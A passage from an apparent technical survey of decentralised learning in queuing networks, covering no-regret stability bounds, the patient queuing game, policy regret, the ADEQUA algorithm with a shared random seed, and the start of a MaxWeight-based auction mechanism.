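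The new reward also fits the proof. The potential function is now ½ Σ Qᵢ(Qᵢ − 1), which depends on queue lengths instead of ages. If a packet moves from a queue of 10 to a queue of 4, the sender's reward is 6 and the potential falls by 5. Apart from this difference of one, a queue's reward equals the drop in the whole system's potential. The rest of the argument is similar to before. Either a server handles packets from long queues, or it leaves openings that a long queue could have used, which adds to that queue's regret. Adding the two bounds counts each reward at most twice.

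The condition for stability is that, for some β > 0 and any weights αᵢ ≥ 0 on the queues and servers (with zero for servers at the end of the network), there is a set of links for which

½ (1 − β) Σ (αᵢ − αⱼ)μⱼ > Σ αᵢλᵢ.

The first sum runs over the chosen links from i to j, with at most one link into and one link out of each queue or server. The second runs over the sources where packets enter the network. Without the factor ½(1 − β), this is the condition for central control. A capacity factor above 2 is therefore enough again, whatever the number of layers.

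This version requires more information than whether a packet got through. Each queue needs the lengths of the queues at the servers it can reach, and each server needs the lengths of the queues that send to it. This information is still local, but neighbours have to share it truthfully.

The learning condition is also stricter than it looks, because rewards can now be as large as the backlog, and the regret bounds of algorithms such as EXP3 grow in proportion to the largest possible reward. But Fu and colleagues assume a regret bound that depends only on the window length, the permitted failure probability and the size of the network. The proof can probably be repaired, since the downward drift of the potential also grows with the backlog, but they don't do this.

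The factor of 2 also holds for two variations on the layered network. In one, a packet's type determines which servers can handle it, so packets waiting at the same place may need different routes. In the other, an adversary rather than a random process decides when each source receives a packet, provided that no source i receives more than λᵢw packets in any w consecutive steps.

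## Why queues with low regret can still grow, and what patience changes (2020 to 2023)

When servers take the oldest packet first, no-regret queues are stable if the capacity factor is above 2. Gaitonde and Tardos also showed that no smaller factor is enough for every system. In their example, no queue could have done better with any other server, and the backlog still grows forever.

### A crowded server that no queue regrets using

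The example has n queues and n servers, with

λ = (n + 1)/n² for every queue, μ₁ = 1, and μ₂ = … = μₙ = (n − 1)/n².

With n = 4, each queue receives 0.3125 packets per step, one server never fails, and the three weak servers have μ = 0.1875. Suppose all four queues always use the good server. It clears one packet per step, so each queue clears 0.25. A queue that always used a weak server instead would clear only 0.1875, so no queue has any regret. But each queue receives 0.0625 more packets per step than it clears, so its backlog grows by 62,500 packets over a million steps.

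Oldest-first selection usually protects a queue that falls behind, but it doesn't help here because all four queues fall behind at the same speed. It only ensures that they share the good server equally. That server serves packets in timestamp order, and after a million steps it has only reached those from about step 800,000.

A central controller would also use the weak servers. Together the four servers can clear 1.5625 packets per step, and 1.25 arrive, so the capacity factor is 1.25. For n queues it is

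(2n² − 2n + 1)/(n² + n),

which is 1.65 for ten queues, 1.96 for 100 and 1.996 for 1,000. Whatever factor below 2 we choose, a large enough system of this kind exceeds it and still fills up.

If we change the example so that the arrival rates are just above 1/n and the weak servers' rates are just below 1/n, the queues still gain nothing by leaving the good server, and the capacity factor is close to (2n − 1)/n. Fu and colleagues proved that any factor above (2n − 1)/n is enough for n queues, so their improved bound is the best possible.

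The formal proof has to account for a weak server doing unusually well for a while by luck. Gaitonde and Tardos divide time into windows that last 1, 4, 9, 16 steps and so on, because unlucky windows would keep occurring if they all had the same length. They prove that, with probability 1, every queue has zero regret in all but finitely many windows.

The proof assigns every queue to the good server, so it doesn't show that learners would end up there. Sentenac and colleagues tested this by simulating the four-queue system with EXP3.P.1, and the backlogs kept growing.

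### Gaining priority by using the worse server

A smaller example from Gaitonde and Tardos shows that queues can grow even when they have no regret. Two queues each have λ = 0.51, and the servers have μ = 1 and μ = 0.49. If both queues always use the better server, each clears 0.5 packets per step. Neither has any regret, because the other server would have cleared only 0.49. But each backlog grows by 0.01 packets per step.

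Both backlogs would shrink if the second queue used the worse server in a random 10 per cent of steps and the first queue changed nothing. As long as both have packets waiting, the better server still clears one packet per step, and the worse server adds 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 on average. The total of 1.049 exceeds the 1.02 packets that arrive per step. Any share between about 4 and 96 per cent would also work.

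The second queue benefits indirectly. Whenever it leaves the better server to the first queue, the first queue is certain to clear a packet, and its next packet is on average about two steps younger. When both queues next use the better server, the second queue's packet is then more likely to be older. Oldest-first selection keeps the two queues' ages close together, so while they work off a backlog, each clears half of the total, or about 0.525 packets per step. For the second queue to reach that rate, the better server must choose its packet in about 53 per cent of the steps in which both queues use that server, up from 50 per cent.

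Measured by regret, the second queue is making a mistake. It succeeded 49 per cent of the time when it used the worse server, but would have succeeded about 53 per cent of the time at the better one if everyone's recorded behaviour had stayed the same. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time, and a no-regret learner would go back to the better server. Gaitonde and Tardos report that EXP3 and similar algorithms behaved in this short-sighted way in simulations.

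### The patient game

To study queues that look further ahead, Gaitonde and Tardos define the patient queuing game. Each queue i chooses a fixed probability pᵢⱼ of using each server j and draws from these probabilities whenever it has a packet. Its cost is

cᵢ = lim Tᵢ(t)/t as t goes to infinity,

where Tᵢ(t) is the age of its oldest packet at step t. Keeping this cost low also keeps the long-run growth of the backlog low. In an equilibrium, no queue can reduce its cost by changing its own probabilities.

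The cost comes from a random process, but Gaitonde and Tardos prove that it has a definite value that we can calculate. For one queue and one server, the age grows by 1 − μ/λ per step if λ exceeds μ, since each cleared packet lowers it by 1/λ on average. With several queues, take any group S and suppose that its packets have priority over all others. The ratio of the packets it clears to the packets it receives is

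f(S) = Σⱼ μⱼ (1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)) / Σᵢ λᵢ,

where i runs over the queues in S. The product is the probability that no queue in the group uses server j.

The calculation finds the group S with the smallest ratio f(S). If the ratio is at least 1, no queue's age grows in proportion to time. If it is below 1, every queue in the group ages by 1 − f(S) per step. These queues eventually get priority because their packets are much older than the rest. The calculation then reduces each server's rate to what this group leaves over and repeats the search among the other queues.

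When both queues in the example use only the better server, the ratio for the pair is 1/1.02, or about 0.98, and each queue's oldest packet ages by about 0.02 per step. When the second queue uses the worse server 10 per cent of the time, the smallest ratio is 1.049/1.02, or about 1.03, and neither queue grows.

An equilibrium always exists, and every equilibrium is stable if the capacity factor is above

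e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

"Stable" has a weaker meaning here than in the result for no-regret queues. It means only that age divided by time goes to zero, so the backlog may still grow slowly. Slow growth and a bounded backlog both have a cost of zero, so the queues have no incentive to prefer either. If the smallest ratio is strictly above 1, the stronger kind of stability holds too.

### The worst equilibrium: choosing servers at random

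The figure 1.58 comes from a system with n queues, n servers that never fail, and no coordination. In each step, each queue picks a server uniformly at random. A given server receives no packet with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows. The servers therefore clear only about 63 per cent of the packets they could.

With 100 queues, each clears about 0.634 packets per step. If packets arrive at each queue at rate λ = 0.64, every backlog grows by about 0.006 packets per step, even though the capacity factor is 1/0.64, or about 1.56. A central controller could give every queue its own server and clear every packet on arrival.

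This is an equilibrium because the other 99 queues use all servers equally often. If one queue shifts some of its probability from one server to another, the total number of packets that clear stays the same, and since all the queues age together, that queue gains nothing. Giving each queue its own server is also an equilibrium, but the theorem has to cover the worst case.

### Why no equilibrium is worse

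Gaitonde and Tardos prove the bound by gradually turning any equilibrium into this kind of random choice and showing that the change never lets the queues clear more packets.

If the k fastest-aging queues in an equilibrium each picked uniformly at random among the k best servers, each of those servers would be idle with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is always below 1/e. The group would then use more than 63 per cent of those servers' capacity. With a capacity factor above 1.58, it would clear packets faster than it receives them. The proof must therefore show that the group clears at least as many packets in equilibrium as it would by choosing servers at random.

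Call the sum of the k queues' probabilities of using a server its load. In the random pattern, each of the k best servers has a load of 1 and all others have a load of 0. The proof moves probability, a little at a time, from servers with too much load to servers with too little:

1. At the equilibrium, no queue gains from such a move, so the first small move doesn't increase the number of packets the group clears.
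2. Later moves are even less useful, because there are now fewer rivals at the server the queue is leaving and more at the one it is joining.
3. When all the loads match, the proof evens out the queues' probabilities at each server. For a given load, this makes a server idle as often as possible. With two queues and a load of 1, for example, the server is never idle if one queue always uses it, but idle a quarter of the time if each uses it half the time.

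One difficulty with the first item is that a queue may belong to several groups tied for the smallest ratio. Gaitonde and Tardos give an example with four queues and three servers that never fail. Each of the two outer queues always uses its own outer server. Each of the two inner queues uses the middle server with probability 0.73 and the nearest outer server with probability 0.27. With priority, the inner pair clears 0.73 packets per queue, as does the group of all four. If an inner queue used the middle server slightly more often, the four together would clear more packets, but the inner pair would clear fewer and fall behind, so the inner queue does not change its choice.

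The proof handles this by moving the queues in order, starting with those that belong only to the larger tied groups, here the outer queues. By the time it reaches the inner queues, no outer queue still uses an overloaded server. If moving an inner queue then raised the total for everyone, the same move would have helped every tied group that matters to that queue at the equilibrium, which is impossible.

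Most proofs about selfish behaviour compare an equilibrium with a good outcome in one step. Gaitonde and Tardos report that considering only switches to a single other server gives a bound of 2, no better than for no-regret learners. They improve on this by following small shifts of probability. Their argument does not extend easily to systems where each queue can use only some of the servers. For those systems, Fu and colleagues prove stability only above a factor of 2.

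The two-queue example has a capacity factor of 1.49/1.02, or 1.46, so the general theorem does not cover it. But the proof gives a lower threshold when there are few queues, because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is then well below 1/e:

| Number of queues | No-regret queues | Equilibria of the patient game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Any number | 2 | 1.58 |

With two queues, a factor of 1.46 guarantees stability for patient learners but not for no-regret learners. Every equilibrium of the example is therefore stable, despite the gap in the general theorem.

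### What patient queues need to know

The patient game assumes that each queue already knows how its choices affect its long-run growth. To calculate this, a queue would need all the arrival and service rates and the other queues' probabilities, none of which it has in the standard model.

Finding out by experiment would be slow. When both queues in the example use the better server, each backlog grows by an average of 25 packets in 2,500 steps. The number of arrivals typically varies by about as much over that time, so a queue could hardly tell whether its backlog would keep growing. It would have to try each set of probabilities for far longer, while the other queues kept theirs fixed.

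The theorem therefore describes where patient queues could settle, but does not give a learning rule that leads them there. Gaitonde and Tardos leave open whether some natural form of learning reaches an equilibrium of this game, or at least keeps the backlog under control. They also suggest looking beyond fixed probabilities, which prevent a queue from responding to changes over time.

### Regret that includes later effects

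One way to make a learner more patient is to change what it compares itself with. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced in 2012, compares a learner's results with what would have happened if it had followed another policy from the start. For a queue over T steps, Sentenac and colleagues define it as

max over p of E[packets cleared if the queue had always drawn its server from p] − packets actually cleared,

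where p is a fixed set of probabilities over the servers. Unlike ordinary regret, policy regret includes the effect of the alternative on backlogs, packet ages and priority.

In the two-queue example, if both queues always use the better server, each clears about 500,000 packets in a million steps. If the second queue had used the worse server 10 per cent of the time, it would have cleared nearly all of the 510,000 it received. Its policy regret is therefore about 10,000 packets, while its ordinary regret is zero. Any queue with a bounded backlog has low policy regret, because no policy could clear more packets than the queue receives.

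Sentenac and colleagues showed that low policy regret, Tardos's first guess at what a good learner should aim for, isn't enough. In their examples, every queue has low policy regret, but the backlog grows even though the capacity factor is just below 2.

One system that meets the conditions of their proof has 100 queues with λ = 0.01 and 100 servers with μ = 0.0196, so the capacity factor is 1.96. The queues follow a timetable, again in windows of 1, 4, 9, ... steps. For the first 98.5 per cent of each window, they rotate through the servers in pairs, with both queues in a pair using the same server, so half the servers are idle. For the rest of the window, they rotate singly, each with a server to itself.

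The table shows how many packets a queue clears per step if it keeps to the timetable, and roughly how many it would clear if it alone switched to fixed probabilities:

| | Keeps to the timetable | Uses fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs (98.5% of steps) | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |
| Single queues (1.5% of steps) | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| Average | 0.00995 | 0.00985 |

While the others go around in pairs, the queue that switches does slightly better because it often lands on an idle server. This makes its packets younger than the others', so it loses most conflicts. When the others spread out, nearly every server it tries already has a packet with higher priority. If it falls so far behind that it gains priority, all the queues clear about the same number of packets, but the extra collisions have lowered the total. Either way, the queue loses more by leaving the timetable than it gains.

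So no queue would have done better with fixed probabilities. But each receives 0.01 packets per step and clears only 0.00995, so the total backlog grows by about 5,300 packets every million steps. The theorem on the patient game doesn't apply, even though 1.96 is well above 1.58, because these queues coordinate their choices over time instead of drawing them independently from fixed probabilities.

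Sentenac and colleagues conclude that queues probably need some cooperation to be stable below a factor of 2. Their example supports only the narrower claim that low policy regret alone doesn't guarantee stability there. It uses one very specific timetable, and nothing suggests that learners would arrive at it. Policy regret as defined here is also a weak test, because it compares a queue's results only with those of fixed probabilities. During the long first part of each window, a queue could always have a server to itself by moving around the circle one place ahead of its partner. Tardos's slides leave open whether more natural learning processes, perhaps even ordinary no-regret ones, might do better than the worst case.

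### Penalties for late jobs

Another approach keeps the learners short-sighted but changes what they are penalized for. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (Baudin, Scarsini and Venel, 2023) studies players who share a single server. Each period lasts L time units, and the server handles one job per unit. At the start of each period, each of I players receives one new job and chooses when all its jobs will join the line. Jobs that join at the same moment are served in random order. Any job still waiting at the end of the period is late and returns to its owner, who must send it again in the next period.

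Players want to join late, because they lose one unit per job for every time unit from joining until the end of the period. But a late job also adds a penalty C. When I is at most L, the server can handle all the new jobs, so the system can fill up only if players leave the server idle early in the period.

If the penalty C is below 1, a player loses more by joining one unit earlier than it can ever save, so everyone waits until the last moment. With five players and L = 10, the server then handles one job per period while five new ones arrive, so the backlog grows by four jobs per period even though the server could handle ten.

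A large penalty prevents this. Suppose players are strategic but consider only the current period, so that they play an equilibrium of that period's game. Baudin and colleagues prove that the number of jobs never exceeds L + I if

C > (L + I)² L,

which is 2,250 in the example. When there are more than L jobs, the only equilibrium is for everyone to join at the start. The server then works for the whole period and clears L jobs, at least as many as arrive. When there are at most L jobs, some may still be late, but no more than L can return, and I new ones join them. Even in this case, every equilibrium leaves some chance of a late job, although each player could avoid any risk by joining early enough.

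For learning players, Baudin and colleagues use the exponential weight algorithm, a relative of EXP3. Each player runs a separate copy for each number of jobs it may hold, because the best time to join depends on that number. The system is stable if I is less than L and the penalty always exceeds 4kL, where k is the total number of jobs in the system. With L = 10, this condition requires a penalty above 800 when there are 20 jobs and above 8,000 when there are 200. The proof shows that a player with more than 2L² jobs does best by joining at the start, whatever the others do, so the algorithm learns to join then. All these thresholds are sufficient, but the true ones may be much lower.

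These players learn from more than bandit feedback. After each period, the algorithm updates the weight of every possible joining time, which requires the loss each would have produced. The penalty in the learning result also depends on the total number of jobs, so setting it requires a count of them.

The result doesn't carry over directly to queues that choose between servers. In Baudin and colleagues' model, a penalty changes the best choice because players weigh it against waiting longer. In the standard queuing model, a queue with a packet always sends it somewhere, and the server with the most successes also has the fewest failures. With a fixed penalty for each returned packet, the four queues in the first example would therefore still crowd around the good server.

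## Cooperating queues with a shared random seed (2021)

Patient queues can fail below a capacity factor of 1.58 because each draws its server independently. If all the queues based their choices on the same random draw, they could take turns without colliding, as they would under a central controller. Sentenac and colleagues used this idea in a learning algorithm called ADEQUA (A DEcentralized QUeuing Algorithm). They proved that it keeps the system stable whenever the capacity factor is above 1, making it the first decentralised learning algorithm to match the threshold for central control.

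Each queue running ADEQUA estimates every arrival rate and every service rate, works out a schedule for the whole system, and follows its own part of it. The queues send each other no messages, but they must all run the same algorithm.

Once the queues have learned the rates, none has a reason to leave the schedule, because under a stable schedule every queue's cost in the patient game is already zero. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players' random choices depend on a common signal. The argument doesn't cover the learning period, when a queue might gain by using the best server while the others explore.

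### What the queues need in advance

ADEQUA requires more preparation than a no-regret learner. According to Sentenac and colleagues, every queue must know the number of queues, N, which may not exceed the number of servers, K. Each queue also needs:

- its own number from 1 to N, different from all the others
- a clock that agrees with the other queues' clocks, with all queues starting at the same time
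- the same random seed as the others.

A seed is the starting value of a random number generator. Generators with the same seed produce the same sequence, so the queues can draw the same random numbers in every step without communicating. Each queue also needs its own number from 1 to N, because queues with the same algorithm, the same random draws and similar estimates would otherwise all pick the same server.

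The servers follow the standard model and take the oldest packet first. When two packets have the same age, the server picks one at random, and ADEQUA uses this random tie-breaking.

### Testing servers without collisions

At step t, the shared random numbers tell the queues to explore with probability

(N + K) t^(−1/5),

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. With four queues and four servers, every step is an exploring step until about step 33,000. The probability is still about 50 per cent at step one million and 13 per cent at step one billion. This is far more exploration than in the single-queue algorithms of Krishnasamy and colleagues, where the probability falls almost as fast as 1/t.

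The formula includes the factor N + K because each queue has N + K rates to learn. In an exploring step, the queues test servers with probability K/(N + K) and otherwise test each other. As long as the formula is below 1, a given queue therefore tests a given server with probability t^(−1/5).

For a server test, the queues draw a common number n, and queue i goes to server n + i + 1, starting again at server 1 after the last one. With four queues, four servers and n = 1, queues 1 to 4 go to servers 3, 4, 1 and 2. Each queue has a server to itself, so its packet goes unserved only if the server fails. The success rate in these steps is therefore an unbiased estimate of μ.

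This works only if all queues explore in the same steps, because a queue still following its normal schedule could interfere with another queue's test.

### Learning a rival's arrival rate from collisions

A queue can count its own arrivals, but it never sees anyone else's. To estimate them, ADEQUA makes queues collide on purpose.

The queues use the shared random numbers to pick one round of a round-robin tournament, which splits them into pairs, with one queue sitting out if N is odd. The random numbers also assign each pair its own server, with every server equally likely. A queue then sends a packet only if one arrived in that step. If both queues in a pair send one, the packets are equally old, so the server picks one at random.

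Suppose queue i has sent a packet to test queue j. With probability 1 − λⱼ, queue j has nothing new to send, and queue i's packet clears at the average service rate of all servers, μ̄. With probability λⱼ, there are two packets and queue i's chance is halved. Its overall probability of success is

(1 − λⱼ) μ̄ + λⱼ μ̄/2 = (1 − λⱼ/2) μ̄.

Queue i already has an estimate of μ̄ from its server tests. If S is its success rate in tests of queue j, it can solve for the arrival rate:

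λⱼ = 2 − 2S/μ̄.

For example, if μ̄ = 0.5 and S = 0.4, queue j's arrival rate is 0.4. Interference from rivals normally makes a returned packet hard to interpret, but here it provides information.

The estimate is more sensitive to errors than a direct count. At μ̄ = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in S becomes an error of 0.04 in λⱼ, and at μ̄ = 0.1 it becomes 0.2. Queues with few arrivals also learn slowly, since a queue with λ = 0.01 sends a packet in only one of every hundred such tests.

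The tests depart from the usual rule that a queue sends its oldest packet, and they need servers that break ties at random. If the tie-breaking rule is unknown, Sentenac and colleagues suggest that queue j send the packet that arrived one step earlier. The server always chooses that packet over queue i's, so queue i succeeds with probability (1 − λⱼ)μ̄. The queues must then decide at random, one step in advance, whether to explore, so that queue j can set the packet aside.

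### From estimates to a common schedule

In all other steps, the queues use what they have learned. Each one does three things:

1. From its estimates, it computes a table showing what share of the time each queue should use each server.
2. It splits the table into assignments that give every queue a different server, each with a weight.
3. It uses a shared random number between 0 and 1 to pick an assignment, and sends a packet to its own server in that assignment.

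The central controller described earlier does the same with the true rates. Take the earlier example of two queues with arrival rates 0.5 and 0.4 and two servers with service rates 0.8 and 0.2. With exact estimates, ADEQUA's table is:

| | Share of strong server | Share of weak server | Packets cleared per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue 1 (λ = 0.5) | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.55 |
| Queue 2 (λ = 0.4) | 41.7% | 58.3% | 0.45 |

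Both queues can clear 0.05 more packets per step than they receive, the largest margin both can have at once. In the table, queue 1 uses the strong server and queue 2 the weak one if the shared number is below 0.583, and otherwise they swap. Once exploration is rare, the average backlogs approach 4.5 packets for queue 1 and 4.4 for queue 2.

Suppose queue 2 overestimates queue 1's arrival rate as 0.51. It then calculates that queue 1 should have the strong server in 59.2 per cent of steps. The queues disagree only when the shared number falls between 0.583 and 0.592. Both then use the weak server, which happens in 0.8 per cent of steps. This lowers their combined service rate by about 0.007 packets per step, much less than their combined margin of 0.1.

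An error in the clock does far more damage. If queue 2 is one step behind, it uses the previous step's random number, which is independent of queue 1's current choice. The queues then collide in 49 per cent of steps and together clear 0.76 packets per step, while 0.9 arrive, so their backlog grows forever even if they know the rates perfectly.

Sentenac and colleagues left open how to stabilise queues that are not synchronised. They suggested looking at Glauber dynamics, a method from network scheduling in which a good schedule emerges from random local changes. Boursier and Perchet write in their survey that the extension to asynchronous queues, or to queues that come and go, is still challenging.

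### Why similar estimates can lead to different tables

Small errors did little harm in the example because the table changed only slightly. The standard ways of computing such a table don't guarantee that a small error will change it only slightly, because they begin by sorting the rates, and a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal rates.

Suppose two queues have arrival rates 0.4 and 0.3, two servers both have μ = 0.5, and the busier queue gets whichever server looks better. Queue 1 estimates the service rates as 0.501 and 0.500, so it uses server A. Queue 2 estimates them as 0.500 and 0.501, so it expects queue 1 to use server B and uses server A itself. The queues collide in every step and together clear an average of 0.5 packets per step, while 0.7 arrive. More data may not help, because the servers are equally good and chance decides which one looks better.

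ADEQUA avoids this by choosing the table P that minimises

maxᵢ [−ln(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼμⱼ − λᵢ)] + ‖P‖²/(2K).

Here Pᵢⱼ is queue i's share of server j, and ‖P‖² is the sum of the squares of all the shares. The expression inside the logarithm is what queue i would clear minus what it receives. The first term becomes very large if this difference is close to zero for any queue, so the optimisation favours the queue with the smallest difference. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the solution from changing abruptly. It is smallest when every queue divides its time equally among the servers.

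Without the regulariser, the optimisation would make the same mistake as the sorting rule in this example. Giving queue 1 the server that looks better improves its position by only 0.001 packets per step, but nothing would penalise an extreme table. With the regulariser, queue 1 calculates that it should use server A in 50.5 per cent of steps, while queue 2 calculates that queue 1 should use it in 49.5 per cent, so they collide in 1 per cent of steps. If their errors were ten times smaller, they would collide in 0.1 per cent.

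The system's margin, Δ, is the amount by which every arrival rate could rise before central control fails. Sentenac and colleagues prove that if all the errors are small compared with Δ, an error of size x changes the table by at most the order of Kx/Δ. The regulariser can reduce the queues' margins, but with accurate estimates each queue still has a margin of at least about 61 per cent of Δ. If the estimates are so poor that no table seems to work, queue i uses server i.

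### A fixed order of assignments

Two queues with the same table can still collide if they split it differently. In the example with the strong and weak servers, suppose queue 2 lists the two assignments in the opposite order from queue 1. Queue 2 then swaps when the shared number is below 0.417, while queue 1 swaps when it is above 0.583. They agree only when the number lies between these values, so they collide in 83 per cent of steps even though both tables are right.

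With three or more servers, the queues could also choose different assignments. If three queues each use each of three servers a third of the time, an equal mixture of three of the six possible assignments produces this table, and so does an equal mixture of the other three.

The standard method for splitting a table, Birkhoff's algorithm, picks any assignment that uses only positive shares. It gives the assignment a weight equal to the smallest of those shares, subtracts the weighted assignment from the table and repeats until nothing is left. A small change in the table can change which assignment the algorithm picks, and every later choice depends on what remains.

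ADEQUA therefore puts all possible assignments in a fixed order. Beforehand, the queues agree on a random weight for each pair of queue and server, and an assignment's weight is the sum of its pairs' weights. At each stage, the algorithm takes the lowest-weight assignment whose pairs all still have positive shares. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, finds this assignment without listing them all. The result is a list of at most K² − K + 1 assignments, or 13 for four servers.

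The order ensures that similar tables have similar weights. The weight of the first assignment is the smallest of the shares it uses, and the smallest of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change among them. If the shares change only slightly, so does that weight, and so do the shares left after subtracting it. The next weight therefore also changes only slightly, and so on. *Differentiable Extensions with Rounding Guarantees for Combinatorial Optimization over Permutations* (Nerem, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to turn problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities into smooth ones that a computer can solve by gradual improvement.

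### A bound that is exponential in the square of the number of servers

"Slightly" conceals a problem. If two tables differ by at most x in every share, the first weights can differ by x. After subtraction, the remaining shares can differ by 2x, so the second weights can also differ by 2x. The possible difference doubles with each assignment, and two tables may together use up to 2(K² − K + 1) assignments. Sentenac and colleagues prove that two queues follow different assignments with probability at most

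2^(2(K² − K + 1)) · x.

For four servers, the factor is about 67 million, so the tables would have to match to about ten decimal places to guarantee disagreement in at most 1 per cent of steps. This is probably far too pessimistic, since for two servers the factor is 64 but the true probability of disagreement is just x, as in the examples above.

The factor reappears in the stability theorem. For a capacity factor above 1, the expected backlog of each queue at every time is at most a constant times

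KN · (NK)^(5/2) · 2^(5(K² − K + 1)) / [(min(1, Kμ̄) λ_min)^(5/4) Δ⁵],

where λ_min is the smallest arrival rate. A similar bound holds for every power of the backlog, so the system is also strongly stable in Gaitonde and Tardos's sense.

A rough calculation explains both the Δ⁵ and the exploration rate. Suppose the queues explore with probability of order t^(−a). They accumulate packets while exploring, so the backlog can shrink only once this probability is below the order of Δ, which takes about Δ^(−1/a) steps. The estimates must also be accurate enough. After t steps, each queue has tested each rate on the order of t^(1−a) times, which leaves an error of order t^(−(1−a)/2). The optimisation can magnify this error by a factor of order 1/Δ, and the loss from the resulting collisions must also be less than Δ, so the error must fall to the order of Δ². This takes about Δ^(−4/(1−a)) steps.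 More exploration shortens this second wait but lengthens the first. The two waits are equal at a = 1/5, when both are of order 1/Δ⁵.

The exponential term has a similar explanation. At a = 1/5, errors shrink like t^(−2/5). Reducing them by a factor of 2^(2(K² − K + 1)) therefore takes 2^(5(K² − K + 1)) times as many steps, during which packets accumulate in the worst case.

For four servers, this term alone is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹. In the four-queue system with one crowded server, the other factors raise the bound to about 10³⁰ packets, even without the unspecified constant. A queue in that system receives only about 312,500 packets in a million steps, so the bound does not usefully limit the backlog in a run of that length. The theorem still establishes that the backlog has a limit that does not depend on time. The proof also shows that the expected backlog eventually converges to what it would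 have been if the queues had known the rates and followed the schedule from the start.

Sentenac and colleagues left open whether another way of splitting the table could replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one. Nerem and colleagues prove that the fixed-order method has a finite factor, but their theorem doesn't give its size.

Freund and colleagues trace the exponential term to the use of a fixed schedule, which every queue must compute separately from estimates of all the rates. They also point out that each queue has to solve a costly optimisation problem in every step, and that running ADEQUA becomes difficult with only ten servers. (Their own algorithm, in which queues bid for servers, responds to current backlogs instead.)

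### Two simulations with four queues

Sentenac and colleagues compared ADEQUA with EXP3.P.1 in two systems, each with four queues and four servers. For these runs, they changed the exploration probability to (N + K) t^(−1/4), because the original version explored for too long.

In the example with the strong and weak servers, queue 1 receives 0.5 packets per step and clears about 0.35 when it explores, so its backlog grows by 0.15. In all other steps, if its estimates are good, the backlog shrinks by 0.05. The backlog therefore starts to fall when the exploration probability drops below 25 per cent. Under the original formula, this happens after about a million steps, with roughly 13,000 packets waiting. With the exponent −1/4, it happens after about 66,000 steps, with roughly 1,100 waiting. The theory slightly favours −1/5 for very small margins, but this advantage is irrelevant if the queues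 fall behind for the first million steps.

In the harder test, a system with one crowded server, the backlogs kept growing under EXP3.P.1. With ADEQUA, over the same million steps, they grew during a learning phase and then settled, and all the queues cleared their packets.

In the easier system, the arrival rates were 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, and each service rate was 2.1 times the corresponding arrival rate. This gave a capacity factor of 2.1, high enough for no-regret queues to be stable. Both algorithms kept the backlog under control over 100,000 steps, but ADEQUA took longer to learn. At the end of the run, it was still set to explore in 45 per cent of steps. A queue running EXP3.P.1 only has to find a server that works well for its own packets, whereas ADEQUA has to estimate all eight rates accurately enough for four separate calculations to agree. Sentenac and colleagues concluded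 that individual no-regret learning might be the better choice when the capacity factor is above 2.

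## Cooperating queues that bid for servers (2022 to 2023)

ADEQUA's queues each compute a common schedule from their own estimates of every rate, and they collide when their results differ. Freund and colleagues developed the Decentralized Auction Mechanism, in which each queue instead acts on its own backlog, which it doesn't have to estimate. Queues compete for servers by attaching bids to their packets. They all run the same algorithm and send each other no messages. They don't need identifying numbers or a shared seed, and a server's success rate may differ from queue to queue. Like ADEQUA, the auction keeps the system stable at any capacity factor above 1, but the queues must be given a lower limit on that factor in advance.

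### MaxWeight, the central policy behind the auction

The auction imitates MaxWeight, a central scheduling policy that Tassiulas and Ephremides developed for packet radio networks in *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput* (1992). They proved that it keeps the system stable for every set of arrival rates that any other policy could handle.

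In each step, the controller gives each pair of queue and server a weight equal to the queue's backlog Qᵢ times its success rate μᵢⱼ at that server. It then assigns queues to different servers so that the total weight is as large as possible.

In the earlier example, the strong server has μ = 0.8 and the weak one has μ = 0.2. If queue 1 has 10 packets and queue 2 has 6, giving queue 1 the strong server has a total weight of 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 9.2, and the opposite assignment has 6.8. Queue 1 therefore gets the strong server until queue 2 is longer. Over time the queues share the strong server in proportions that suit their traffic, although the controller doesn't need the arrival rates.

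The sum of the squared backlogs, used as a potential function, shows why this works. Clearing a packet from a queue of length Q lowers the square of its length by 2Q − 1, so an assignment lowers the potential by about twice its weight on average. MaxWeight picks the assignment with the largest drop. New arrivals raise the potential by about 2 Σ λᵢQᵢ.

Let the capacity factor be 1 + ε. When success rates depend on both queue and server, this is the factor by which all arrival rates could rise together before central control fails. Some mixture of assignments serves each queue i at a rate of at least (1 + ε)λᵢ, so the mixture's average weight is at least (1 + ε) Σ λᵢQᵢ. MaxWeight chooses the heaviest assignment, which weighs at least this much, so the potential falls by about 2ε Σ λᵢQᵢ per step, apart from a constant, and the backlog stays bounded.

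A single queue can't run MaxWeight, because it doesn't know how many packets the other queues hold. Those numbers also change at every step, so the queues could hardly keep each other informed even if they could communicate.

### One epoch of the auction

Freund and colleagues solve this with an existing method for selling several items at once. Demange, Gale and Sotomayor published it in 1986, and Bertsekas found it independently for parallel computers. In the original, every item has a public price. A bidder without an item raises the price of the item whose value to them most exceeds its price. When nobody wants to raise a price, the total value of the items to the bidders who get them is close to the maximum.

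Queues can't see public prices, so each one keeps its own. Time runs in epochs of fixed length, and in each epoch a queue that knows its success rates does the following:

1. It notes its backlog Qᵢ at the start and gives server j the weight wᵢⱼ = μᵢⱼQᵢ. These weights stay the same for the whole epoch. All its prices pᵢⱼ start at zero.
2. It finds the server with the largest wᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ, raises its price there by εwᵢⱼ/16, and sends its packets there with that price as the bid.
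3. If none of its packets gets through for L_check steps in a row, it concludes that another queue has outbid it and repeats item 2. If no server has a weight above its price, it stops sending for the rest of the epoch.
4. After L_conv steps, it makes no more changes and keeps the same server and the same bid until the epoch ends.

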